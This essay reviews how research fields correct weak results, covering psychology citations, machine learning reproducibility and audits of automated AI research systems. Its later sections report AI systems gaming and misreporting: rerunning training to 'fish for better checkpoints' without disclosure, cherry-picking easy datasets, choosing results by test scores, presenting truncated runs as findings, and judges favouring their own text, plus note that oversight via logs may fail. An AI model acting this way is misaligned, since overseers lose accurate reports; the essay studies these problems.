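Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and referees may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, but say their data cannot test this. *Citation counts and journal impact factors* provides some support. Journals with higher impact factors, meaning more citations per article, published slightly weaker statistical evidence, although the difference was too small to matter much for any one paper. In a subset of 100 psychology studies, more surprising findings tended to replicate less often, but the evidence was inconclusive.

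A reader of Gelman's post argued that journals could produce the same pattern without lowering their standards. Suppose every study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. If half of all ordinary hypotheses are true, 94% of the positive results about them will be correct (0.40 ÷ 0.425). If only one surprising hypothesis in ten is true, the figure falls to 64% (0.08 ÷ 0.125). To restore it to 94%, a journal would have to require a p-value below about 0.006 for surprising results. If editors hold every paper to the same standard, the surprising findings they publish will therefore fail more often than the ordinary ones. Surprising findings also attract attention, and Wu and colleagues found that media coverage was associated with a higher estimated chance of failure.

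Sceptical researchers probably cite weak findings mainly because many citations matter little to the citing paper's argument. An author may cite a famous experiment to show that a topic is important, or to persuade referees that the new study belongs to an established line of work. The new result does not depend on whether the famous one was right. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data, papers that cited failed findings went on to receive about as many citations as papers that cited successful ones (25.6 and 23.7 on average). This would be expected if the citing papers mostly did not rely on the failed findings, but it would also happen if later readers had not heard of the failures either.

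Other authors may not have read the paper, or may have copied the reference from someone else's list. That would help explain why most of the articles Letrud and Hernes examined affirmed the myths that the papers they cited had debunked. Copying would also slow any decline in citations. If 40% of a paper's new citations are copied and half of the researchers who read it stop citing it, new citations fall by only 30% at first.

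A forecaster who bets on a weak finding loses tokens when it fails, but an author who mentions the same finding in an introduction loses nothing. Backing up a doubt with a replication can be difficult, and the result can be hard to publish. Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times that Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, failed to match the results of an AI paper and had the write-up rejected for lack of novelty. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites a study of the 100 journals with the highest impact factors, in which replications made up 1% of published studies. Adding a brief caveat to a citation takes much less effort, so the difficulty of a full replication cannot explain why 88% of later citations have no caveat. Authors may fear annoying a referee who believes the finding, but a simpler explanation seems to be that most of them do not know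 it failed.

If researchers do keep quiet about their doubts, each may assume that everybody else believes the finding. Hanson's paper, subtitled "Encouraging an honest consensus", proposed betting markets, whose public prices would let doubters see how widely their doubts are shared. However, the surveys show little sign of widespread hidden disbelief. The average forecaster gave findings a 61% chance of replicating, but only 49% replicated. Researchers who overrate their literature in private have less scepticism to hide than this explanation requires.

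If an author does not know that a finding failed, and their own result does not depend on it, they have no reason to check. This could explain most of what Serra-Garcia and Gneezy observed.

### What might change citing habits

The obvious remedy is to put the warning where authors will see it. Reference managers could flag a paper when a replication fails, and journals could link each original study to later attempts to repeat it. The planned trial that will email preprint authors about replications should show more clearly how much such warnings achieve. Retraction is the strongest warning a journal can issue, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cite evidence that retracted papers receive significantly fewer citations, though some are still cited for years. A replication flag is milder and would probably have a smaller effect, closer to the 14% average fall in citations that Clark and colleagues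 estimated after failed replications. Flags should also report the size and result of each attempt, because the label "failed" alone would repeat the mistake that Ting and Gelman objected to.

Other proposals concern which papers get published. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest printing the editor's name on each paper and asking that editor for comment if the results fail to replicate. They also favour registered reports, in which referees judge the design of a study before anyone collects the data, so an exciting result cannot sway them. Neither measure would do much about weak findings already published.

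Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the NIH, told Zimmer that the agency would pay for replications of key ideas and was developing a journal to publish them. Jeremy Berg, who once ran one of the agency's institutes, called the plans "painfully naïve". He argued that more places to publish replications will not, on their own, make universities value replications when hiring.

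## How fast machine learning drops results that do not hold up

An author who mentions a weak finding in an introduction seldom suffers for it. Machine learning researchers more often build directly on each other's methods, and those who build on a method that doesn't work usually get bad scores within days, so they drop it quickly. But a machine learning paper also compares its method with older ones and explains why the new one does better, and either can be wrong for years without making anyone's program fail.

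Machine learning's best-known quick change followed the 2012 ImageNet contest, an annual competition in image recognition. A neural network won with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Many researchers had spent years designing image features by hand, but most entrants in 2013 used networks of the same type as the winner. All the teams had tested their methods on the same images, so different test conditions could not explain the result.

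### Defences that lasted weeks

An adversarial example is an input with small changes that cause a model to make an error. For instance, someone might make changes to a photograph of a cat that are too small for a person to notice but lead a classifier to label it a car. Attackers usually work out the changes from the model's gradient, which shows how each small adjustment would affect the model's error.

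Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Their developers claimed the defences would resist even an attacker who knew everything about the model. Seven of the nine relied on hiding or scrambling the gradient, which stops standard attacks from finding harmful changes to the input but doesn't make the model immune to them. If a defence adds randomness, for example, an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. The critique appeared in February 2018, before the conference took place.

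Security claims are easy to refute because one successful attack is enough, but only if the claim is precise. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, quote Nicholas Carlini's 2020 complaint that nobody could ever break the privacy method InstaHide because its authors had not defined what they meant by private.

Weak testing has also outlasted the individual defences. Schaeffer and colleagues list critiques of security and privacy papers from 2017 to 2024. One of those papers won an award in 2022 at ICML, another leading conference. Later that year, Carlini and others showed that its method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative, and that one of its proofs assumed something stronger than what it was meant to prove.

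### Old methods that nobody had tuned

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search. In the late 2010s, papers often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, retested 14 methods from 2006 to 2019. They used the same underlying network for every method, tuned each method's settings on data separate from the test set, and averaged ten runs. The table shows the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

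| Test images | Before metric learning | Contrastive loss (2006) | Triplet loss (2006) | Best later method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.1 | 68.1 | 64.2 | 67.7 |
| Cars | 46.9 | 81.8 | 79.1 | 85.5 |
| Online products | 50.7 | 73.1 | 72.7 | 76.2 |

In this study, the best later methods beat the older ones by three or four points on cars and products, well outside the margin of error. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore goes a little too far when it concludes from the study that "no real progress can be seen". But the gains are tiny compared with the published claims, and on birds a method from 2006 still came first.

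Some authors had used a better network for their own method than for the methods they compared it with. Many had also chosen their settings using the test set. If someone tries ten equally good versions of a method and reports the best score, luck will inflate that score by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, assuming the scores vary independently.

The old methods seem to have scored low partly because a 2016 paper implemented them badly. It set one important value to 1, when about 0.1 works best. Later authors copied its figures instead of running the old methods themselves, a clear case of literature anchoring. They also offered theories of why their methods did better, but Musgrave and colleagues point out that these theories must be wrong where there was no gain to explain.

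In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error, the main problem was luck, because two runs of the same program can end with very different scores. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues studied this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), using a benchmark of 26 Atari games on which most papers had reported three or five runs. They ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each and found that some published rankings were probably wrong. For example, an algorithm called CURL had looked better than an older one called DER because CURL was scored with a more generous method. When Agarwal's team scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result.

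"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" estimates that the usual comparison of median scores needs 50 to 100 runs to be reliable, and few research groups have the computing power for that many. Even five runs on the full Atari benchmark, which has more than 50 games, take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor.

The paper won an award, and its recommended error bars became popular. But they show uncertainty about a method's average score, and Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) complain in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers still often overlook how much individual runs differ. In one of their tests, a widely used algorithm failed to learn to swing up a pendulum in about 30% of runs. Suppose 70 of 100 runs score 800 and the other 30 score zero. The mean is 560 with a standard error of about 37, so error bars of one standard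 error would run from about 520 to 600, although no run scored in that range.

Research on pruning, which shrinks a neural network by removing some of its connections, had too few comparisons between methods. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, reviewed 81 papers. More than a quarter did not compare their method with any other pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs, and the most common pairing of dataset and design appeared in only 22 papers. Pruning clearly works, but Blalock's team could not tell which methods were best or how far the field had advanced in three decades. In 2023 Wang, Qin and colleagues, in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, still found several papers with badly chosen settings.

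Dozens of the methods in Blalock's review never appeared in a later comparison. Researchers had dropped them about as fast as possible, but without finding out whether they should have. One popular method from 2015, which removes the connections with the smallest weights, reintroduced an idea from 1989.

### Errors that break nothing

Doc2Vec turns a document into a list of numbers that a classifier can use. Le and Mikolov introduced it in May 2014 in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents*. They used it to help tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones and reported an accuracy of 92.6%.

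In December Tomas Mikolov co-authored another paper, *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (Mesnil, Mikolov and colleagues, 2014). He and his colleagues explained in a footnote that they could obtain the 92.6% only if they did not shuffle the data, and that they considered the result invalid. The favourable and unfavourable reviews were probably in separate blocks, so a review's position revealed which kind it was. Their own version of Doc2Vec scored 88.7%, which means it made about 50% more errors than the 92.6% result implied. A simple classifier based on words and short phrases scored 91.9%.

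The correction came quickly, within seven months, but it was in a footnote to a different paper, where hardly anyone would look for it. Mikolov also said publicly that the original results were not reproducible. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Doc2Vec had nearly 14,000 citations by 2025, and readers still had to piece the story together from scattered online comments.

Those citations are not all mistakes. In *An Empirical Evaluation of doc2vec*, Lau and Baldwin (2016) noted that others had struggled to reproduce the original results, but found that the method performed well when trained on large collections of text. Someone who cites Doc2Vec as a useful tool may be right, even though the record result that helped make it famous was false.

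Its predecessor, word2vec, went even longer with a faulty description. Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, report that the 2013 paper and its released code do not perform the same steps, and that nobody publicly documented the mismatch for six years. The code worked, so people used it. Raff and Farris argue that the field might have understood word2vec sooner without the released code, because others would have failed to rebuild the method from the paper and demanded an explanation. They admit that the evidence for this is thin. Without the code, researchers might also have lost a useful method.

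A wrong formula survived for about four years in research on training language models. A common technique has a model write n answers and keeps the one that a second model scores highest. A 2020 paper from OpenAI gave an equation for the KL divergence, a measure of how far this selection shifts the model's behaviour:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Later researchers used the formula to study how models exploit flaws in their scoring, but it gives only an upper limit. If a model always writes the same answer, picking the best of 16 copies changes nothing, so the true value is zero, but the formula gives about 1.8. Other researchers had published the correction by 2024, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked whether it changed the earlier results. The error may be small for long answers, which a model seldom repeats exactly.

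People who try to build on a false result may blame themselves. *Homophone Reveals the Truth* (2022) challenges the published results of Speech2Vec, a method for learning the meanings of words from recorded speech. One attempt to reproduce it gave word similarities that correlated with human ratings at 0.08 on one test and −0.15 on another. The paper ends with the story of a master's student who began working on the method in 2018, spent four years pursuing unachievable results, and then wrote the paper.

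### Do reproducible papers receive more citations?

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 162 of them (63.5%), generally counting a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. Publication year made no difference, so any reproducibility crisis in machine learning is not new. Whether the authors had released code made no significant difference either.

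Raff later analysed citations to these papers and found that the reproducible ones had received more. The same study found no such relationship in psychology and economics. Papers with public code also received more citations, which would give authors a selfish reason to share it.

The sample is a serious limitation because Raff chose many of the papers out of personal interest. One programmer's failure to reproduce 93 papers also does not show that all 93 are wrong. The direction of cause is unclear too, since much-cited methods usually attract tutorials and discussion, which could make them easier to reproduce. The result is therefore weak evidence that machine learning researchers reward work they can use.

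Raff withheld the papers' titles, worrying that readers would take "not reproducible by this author" to mean "not reproducible" and that junior researchers would suffer. That was considerate, but it means nobody can use the study to avoid the papers that Raff could not reproduce.

### Why correction stays informal

Journal editors can retract or correct a paper years after it appears, but machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper, no way to attach a correction, and no power to make authors withdraw accepted work. Authors seldom withdraw a paper, even after admitting a mistake. Reviewers have only a few weeks, so they are unlikely to catch every error beforehand. NeurIPS, the largest of these conferences, received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025.

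Critics therefore turn to blogs and social media. In 2024 one researcher found that the inventors of a new training algorithm had compared it with a badly tuned version of the standard one. The researcher reported this on Twitter but never wrote a paper, believing that others in the field would not value one. Posts like this can appear within days, but nobody referees them, and the criticised authors can wait for people to lose interest. A more formal critique may not attract much more attention. One published in the online journal *Distill* has about 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

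Schaeffer and colleagues want the main conferences to open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers would judge a critique by its rigour and by the importance of the work it criticises. Authors whose work is criticised would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper.

The proposal covers more than failed replications, because a result can replicate and still be misleading. Several papers warned of "model collapse", in which models degrade as they train on text written by earlier models. Their experiments assumed that developers would discard all the older data. When models trained on a mixture of real and generated data, they degraded little or not at all. Schaeffer was one of the critics in this dispute and in several of the position paper's other examples, so the paper's account of these disputes is not neutral.

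Some good critiques do get published, as Agarwal's was, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that reviewers are often indifferent to the work under criticism, and that Agarwal's paper arrived after the field had spent years on doubtful comparisons. They also accept that critics make mistakes. One team that attacked a new defence against adversarial examples had to revise its claims after finding errors in its own experiments.

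The case for linking critiques to the papers they criticise seems strongest. It would take little effort, and it would have let readers find the Doc2Vec correction. It is harder to predict whether a separate track would make critics more respected. Little systematic evidence exists, so Schaeffer and colleagues rely partly on anecdotes.

NeurIPS has since adopted a narrower reform. *MLRC 2026* announces that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began as a community experiment at ICLR 2018, will be an official track at the NeurIPS conference in Sydney from 6 to 13 December 2026. Authors must first get their study accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The organisers welcome failures to reproduce a result, tests of whether a finding holds in new settings, and studies that use AI to do the checking. The track gives critics a better reason to write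 up their findings, but the announcement does not mention linking their studies to the original papers.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers took up sparse autoencoders (SAEs) quickly and began to doubt them almost as quickly. The tool comes from interpretability, the part of alignment research that studies what happens inside a model. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts, so people cannot simply read them off. An SAE approximates the list x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

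x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m·d_m

Ideally each direction d stands for one concept, such as legal terminology, and most of the weights z are zero. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the SAE's approximation of x, and the second term penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Nothing in this formula requires the directions to match concepts that the model really uses. Researchers hoped that they would.

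*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the early success of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2023 researchers used them to find readable features in small models, including a feature for DNA sequences. By 2024 they had applied SAEs to much larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from a test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They compared two probes, which are simple classifiers that work on a model's activations, for detecting harmful requests, including ones that used unfamiliar tricks to get past the model's safeguards. One probe could use all the activations, and the other used only a few SAE features. The team expected the SAE probe to generalise better because it had less chance to pick up accidental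 patterns, but it did worse. SAEs did help the team find misleading patterns in its own data, although the team thought simpler methods might have found these too.

The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, at least in the short term. Its reasons were its own failed test, similar failures reported by other groups, known defects in the features, and the rarity of successes against good alternatives. The post acknowledges that the team had invested heavily in SAEs, yet it changed its mind less than two years after the method took off.

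Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the probing test gave little evidence about SAEs in particular. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not improve a probe, and that when a method from outside interpretability does better, researchers should perhaps lower their expectations of interpretability as a whole. Marks had never expected SAEs to give a complete account of a model, and valued them for jobs such as removing a classifier's reliance on gender without labelled examples of gender. But Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words had since proved to work well on that task, which made the SAEs' earlier success less impressive.

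Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual measures of success distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. They first used artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When the features varied realistically in frequency, three of four leading types of SAE explained 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%.

The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on real language models and compared them with versions in which they had kept part of the SAE at or near random values.

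| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well people or software can interpret the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results undermine the measures, but they do not show that SAEs learn nothing, because each partly random version still learned something. In the least constrained version, a direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more, so it could have a learned component of length up to 0.6 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that a high score does not guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features.

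Anthropic's researchers still use SAEs. In June 2026 their *Circuits Updates* called SAEs "a valuable tool" for studying safety-relevant behaviour, such as a model's awareness that someone is testing it. It also described practical problems with them. Even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about trivial matters such as syntax.

To reduce the clutter, researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme trained an SAE on the average of the activations across each turn of a conversation. An AI judge preferred its descriptions to those of an ordinary SAE 77% of the time, but they were less reliable for working out which turn was being described (74% correct, against 95%). Both methods were SAEs, so the comparison does not show whether something simpler would work as well, which was Google DeepMind's question.

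Researchers have therefore mostly lowered their hopes for SAEs but kept using them. That seems reasonable on the evidence so far, because they can use an SAE to find ideas to investigate even if its features are not the model's own concepts, as long as they check those ideas another way.

### What sets the pace

How quickly researchers drop a flawed result probably depends most on how much a good test costs. One attack can refute a defence, and a simple probe takes little computing to train. By contrast, at the rate Agarwal and colleagues give, 100 runs of one algorithm on the full Atari benchmark would take more than 20,000 days on a single graphics processor. Researchers know how to do such a test, as psychiatrists knew how to do a large genetic study, but few can afford it.

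Shared code makes it easier to check whether a method works, and shared benchmarks let people compare methods under the same conditions. Neither helps when researchers copy old scores into their tables, as happened in metric learning.

The influx of new researchers also helps. Submissions to NeurIPS have grown about tenfold in less than ten years, so many researchers have no stake in the methods of a decade ago. But newcomers rarely know what earlier researchers found. A student who starts in 2026 can easily miss a footnote in a 2014 paper or spend months reinventing a pruning method from 1989.

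Many researchers work for companies that need their tools to be useful. This need speeds correction for much the same reason as at BASF. Google DeepMind's team judged SAEs on a task that mattered to people outside interpretability. Company researchers also helped write the critical reviews of metric learning and deep reinforcement learning. But a company has less reason to investigate a tool that already works, and for six years almost everyone who used word2vec was in that position.

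## Whether AI researchers acquire career and prestige incentives

Many of the people in the earlier cases had something to lose by changing their minds. Surgeons had spent years learning one operation, and a young geologist who believed in continental drift in 1962 might have had trouble getting a job. An AI system has no tenure, grants or reputation to protect. If flawed paradigms persist because of researchers' careers, automating research should help a great deal.

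Anyone can tell an AI system to refute its own work, and it loses nothing by succeeding. Its users can also restart it without its earlier conclusions, which is impossible with a human researcher. Yamada and colleagues report that the AI Scientist's most successful manuscript, the one that scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold, described a negative result. But the workshop was partly about ideas that had not worked, so the manuscript fit what the workshop had asked for.

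Restarting a model clears the conversation but leaves its weights, the numbers set during training, unchanged, so every fresh copy starts with the same habits. A model could pick up career-like habits by imitating the human text it learned from, or because training rewarded them. The people running the system could also build them in, on purpose or by accident. The right remedy depends on the source, which is often hard to identify from the behaviour alone.

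### Bad methods without bad intentions

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, show how a field's methods could deteriorate even if none of its members cheated or thought about their careers. Their model has 100 laboratories testing new hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Each laboratory has a power W, which is its chance of detecting a true hypothesis, and an effort level e between 1 and 100. Its chance of a false positive is

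α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

so more effort means fewer false positives. But careful work takes time. In each round, a laboratory starts a new study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2·log₁₀(e)

Laboratories publish all their positive results about new hypotheses and none of their negative ones. After each round, an old laboratory closes, and one that has published a lot founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with occasional small random changes.

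In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. At the lowest effort, the rate is 67%. A laboratory at the lowest effort would see 88% of its published findings turn out false, compared with 36% at the starting effort, but it would publish almost nine times as often. When Smaldino and McElreath held power constant and let effort evolve, effort fell and false findings became more common. Replication slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were replications and the original laboratory's penalty for a failed replication was 100 times its reward for the finding.

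The model itself contained a coding mistake, which Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged in a 2023 correction to the article. In one version, laboratories could also evolve to do more replications, and the average replication rate rose slowly. Smaldino and McElreath had attributed the rise to weak selection in favour of replicating, but because of the mistake, the evolved rate never affected what a laboratory did, so selection could not have favoured it. Their main conclusions still held. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* describes how another team rebuilt the model without the original authors' involvement and later discussed the results with them.

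The model does not require the laboratories to employ people. Developers keep the versions of an AI model that score best and discard the others. The AI Scientist does something similar within a single project, starting each stage of its experiments from the best-performing result of the previous stage. Reinforcement learning also works by selection. An AI model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. If graders give higher scores to clear positive results, the model will learn to produce them, much as authors learn what referees like. These forms of selection can all happen far faster than one laboratory can found another.

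Automation could also weaken the selection for bad methods, since software might make careful work almost as quick as careless work. The figures in the table, calculated from Smaldino and McElreath's equations, show how much that would help and how much it would help to reward negative results as much as positive ones. They are the average number of rewarded results per round, excluding replications.

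| Assumption | Careful laboratory (e = 75) | Careless laboratory (e = 1) | Careless laboratory's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.078 | 0.68 | 8.7 times |
| Careful work takes no extra time | 0.125 | 0.68 | 5.4 times |
| Negative results count equally | 0.625 | 1 | 1.6 times |
| Both changes | 1 | 1 | None |

If labour becomes cheap but nothing else changes, careless laboratories keep most of their advantage because they still get more positive results. What the grader rewards matters more than the cost of labour.

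Current models seem to lean towards positive claims. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that AI models had derived from the scientists' own recent papers. No model proposed a null hypothesis (that some effect does not exist) unprompted, which people do more freely. Models may have learned this tendency from journals, which print few negative results, or from graders who find null hypotheses dull, but the study cannot show which.

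### What AI research systems leave out

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether AI research systems take the same shortcuts as ambitious people. They audited Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They invented a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes, to make sure that neither system had seen it before.

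Luo's team first tested whether the systems would choose easy benchmarks. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, knowing only their coded names and the best previous score on each. The AI Scientist took 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five tiers. When Luo's team removed the previous scores, the share was 18.0%, about what chance would produce. This looks like cherry-picking, though a high previous score might also suggest a well-made dataset, and only about a third of the system's research plans named any dataset. Agent Laboratory showed no sign of choosing by difficulty. In 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list.

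Luo and colleagues next tested whether the systems cheated by looking at the test data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so a score well above 80% or 70%, respectively, would be suspicious. Neither system looked at the test data, but in five of 20 runs The AI Scientist scored above these limits, three times with a perfect score, after using only part of the data or making up its own dataset. Its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

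The audit also found no sign that the systems deliberately reported whichever measure made them look better. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order in which the instructions listed the measures. When one particular measure was listed first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, although the other would have looked better in half of them.

The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory both selected results after the fact. Luo's team took sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst, and had each system's selection component choose one to take forward. Then they reversed the test scores but left the training and validation scores unchanged. A sound procedure would ignore the reversal, because researchers are supposed to keep test scores out of such decisions. The AI Scientist never chose the bottom-ranked experiment before the reversal but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards.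 Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

Little of this resembles ambition. Some of it is carelessness, and the selection of results is largely a design fault, because the developers gave the selection component access to the test scores. They could hide those scores until the end, as good practice in machine learning requires, but the audit did not test that fix.

Luo's team also tested whether an outside checker could catch the problems. A separate AI model looked for all four faults in a mixture of sound and flawed projects, some of which the team had spoiled by hand. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% when also given the code and the logs of the system's work. Even with the code and logs, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten were flawed, only about 22% of the projects it flagged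 would actually be flawed (0.078 ÷ 0.348).

The audited systems ran on models that are now old, and more capable models have behaved worse in at least one respect. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved at most 15% of the original method's improvement after an adjustment for its slowness, and Fable's achieved none.

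Both models then reran nearly identical training runs until luck produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model it was training). Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also overstated the novelty of methods that built on existing work.

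This is close to what a scientist does when they need a publication and have only a null result. Owen and Bye think it is probably reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, but they do not rule out confusion. The models had no career incentive, though the task did set them a score to beat. Epoch staff discovered the reruns by checking the models' work, so access to logs again proved an effective remedy, but it took a lot of human effort. Log access will work less well if future models leave fewer traces of what they are doing.

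Some misleading reports are simpler mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which a journal that favored striking results might well have published.

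### Do AI reviewers favour their own work?

If graders decide which habits spread, their biases matter a great deal, and more graders are now AI models. Yamada and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer to score The AI Scientist's papers and compare versions of the system. On papers from 2025, its decisions agreed with the conference's about as well as human reviewers agree with one another. But it accepted 52% of the papers the conference had rejected, compared with 17% in an earlier study of human reviewers. A developer who used it to choose between systems would therefore be relying on a lenient grader.

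An AI judge may also be partial. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that models favour their own text over other text more than human readers do. Training models to be better or worse at recognising their own writing also changed this self-preference, which suggests that recognition is part of the cause. For some models and datasets, swapping the labels that named each text's author reversed the preference, so the judge was responding to the name, as a human referee might respond to a famous one.

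Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

A model can also approve its own bad work because it judges quality poorly, even if it isn't partial to that work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that six leading models tried real tasks from Epoch's work and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. A model that cannot tell a clear chart from a cluttered one will probably draw a cluttered chart and then approve it, without recognising the chart as its own. Partiality and poor judgement would both lead a system that judges its own research to keep work it should have thrown out. Hiding the author's identity might help if the judge favours work labelled as its own, while poor judgement calls for a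 better judge.

Evans's study tried to build an AI judge of research ideas. Existing AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings, and giving them extra literature or telling them to act as scientists barely helped. Training a fairly small model on the ratings worked much better. It beat leading models by up to 27% and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. But the scientists preferred ideas resembling their own. A judge trained to predict their ratings will presumably learn this preference too, and could then apply it to every proposal it evaluates.

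### Famous names

AI reviewers can reproduce some of the deference that human reviewers show to star scientists, which does not depend only on a reviewer's career. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, to act as editor and reviewer for ten recent papers from *PNAS*, a leading journal. They gave the papers 40 invented author names and four real universities: Harvard, Stanford and two much less prestigious public universities in the same states. The model had no memory between requests, so the team could send it the same paper thousands of times, and they collected 402,500 responses in total.

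Affiliation with the less prestigious universities lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. The editor's penalty remained significant in the physical, biological and social sciences after correction for the large number of tests. Recommendations to reject rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, but the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.045 before any correction). There was stronger evidence that women fared worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, with the gap in rejections differing by 1.6 percentage points.

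The effects are small, and all ten papers were good enough for *PNAS*. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline papers, which is plausible but untested. They also had no human reviewers read the same manuscripts, so the study can't show whether prestige affects software's reviews more or less than people's.

Howell and colleagues describe an experiment on more than 1,000 economics papers in which AI reviewers could tell good papers from bad but still rated papers higher when they seemed to come from a prominent man or an elite university. An audit of nine models on machine learning papers found that they consistently favoured highly ranked institutions. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites studies in which AI reviewers also favoured seniority and a strong publication record.

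This bias probably comes from human text. When Howell's team asked another OpenAI model to invent CVs for the same names and universities, the model gave tenure far more often to people at Harvard and Stanford. In reality, tenure is more common at universities that do less research. The model had apparently learned to associate prestige with success in general, and applied that association where it was false.

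Telling a model to be fair produces superficial or unstable improvements, according to studies that Howell and colleagues cite. Training may work better. In Howell's study, the average effects of gender and race were tiny. From the pattern of results, the team guesses that developers have trained models to avoid those biases but have not tried to remove the bias towards prestige. Training may also hide a preference without removing it, since the audit of nine models found that biases absent from a model's stated ratings could reappear in the probabilities it gave to different ratings.

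Howell and colleagues recommend removing names and affiliations from a paper before giving it to a model. There is good evidence that this works on people. In a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, hiding authors' identities reduced acceptances for authors from top institutions. In principle it should work even better on software, which has access only to the text it receives.

A model may be able to tell who wrote a paper from the text alone. After the team removed the names from ten papers, GPT-4o-mini still correctly identified who wrote six of them, because earlier versions or news coverage had been in its training data. The team had to alter the titles and abstracts before it stopped recognising them. Newer models are trained on more text and will probably recognise more papers, and famous scientists' papers are the most likely to have circulated early. Blinding is still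 worth doing, but before relying on blinding, a journal should check whether its model can guess who wrote a paper.

### The people who direct the systems

Even if an AI system has no career ambitions, the people who use it may. Smaldino and McElreath cite a study of junior evolutionary biologists hired by CNRS, the French national research agency, which found that the average number of papers they had published when hired rose from 12.5 in 2005 to 22 in 2013. Applicants for such posts have an obvious reason to use software that writes plausible papers. AI-written papers have already passed peer review, and Luo and colleagues worry that unscrupulous researchers will submit large numbers of them under their own names. Yamada's team agreed in advance to withdraw any AI-written paper that passed, but other people have no such obligation.

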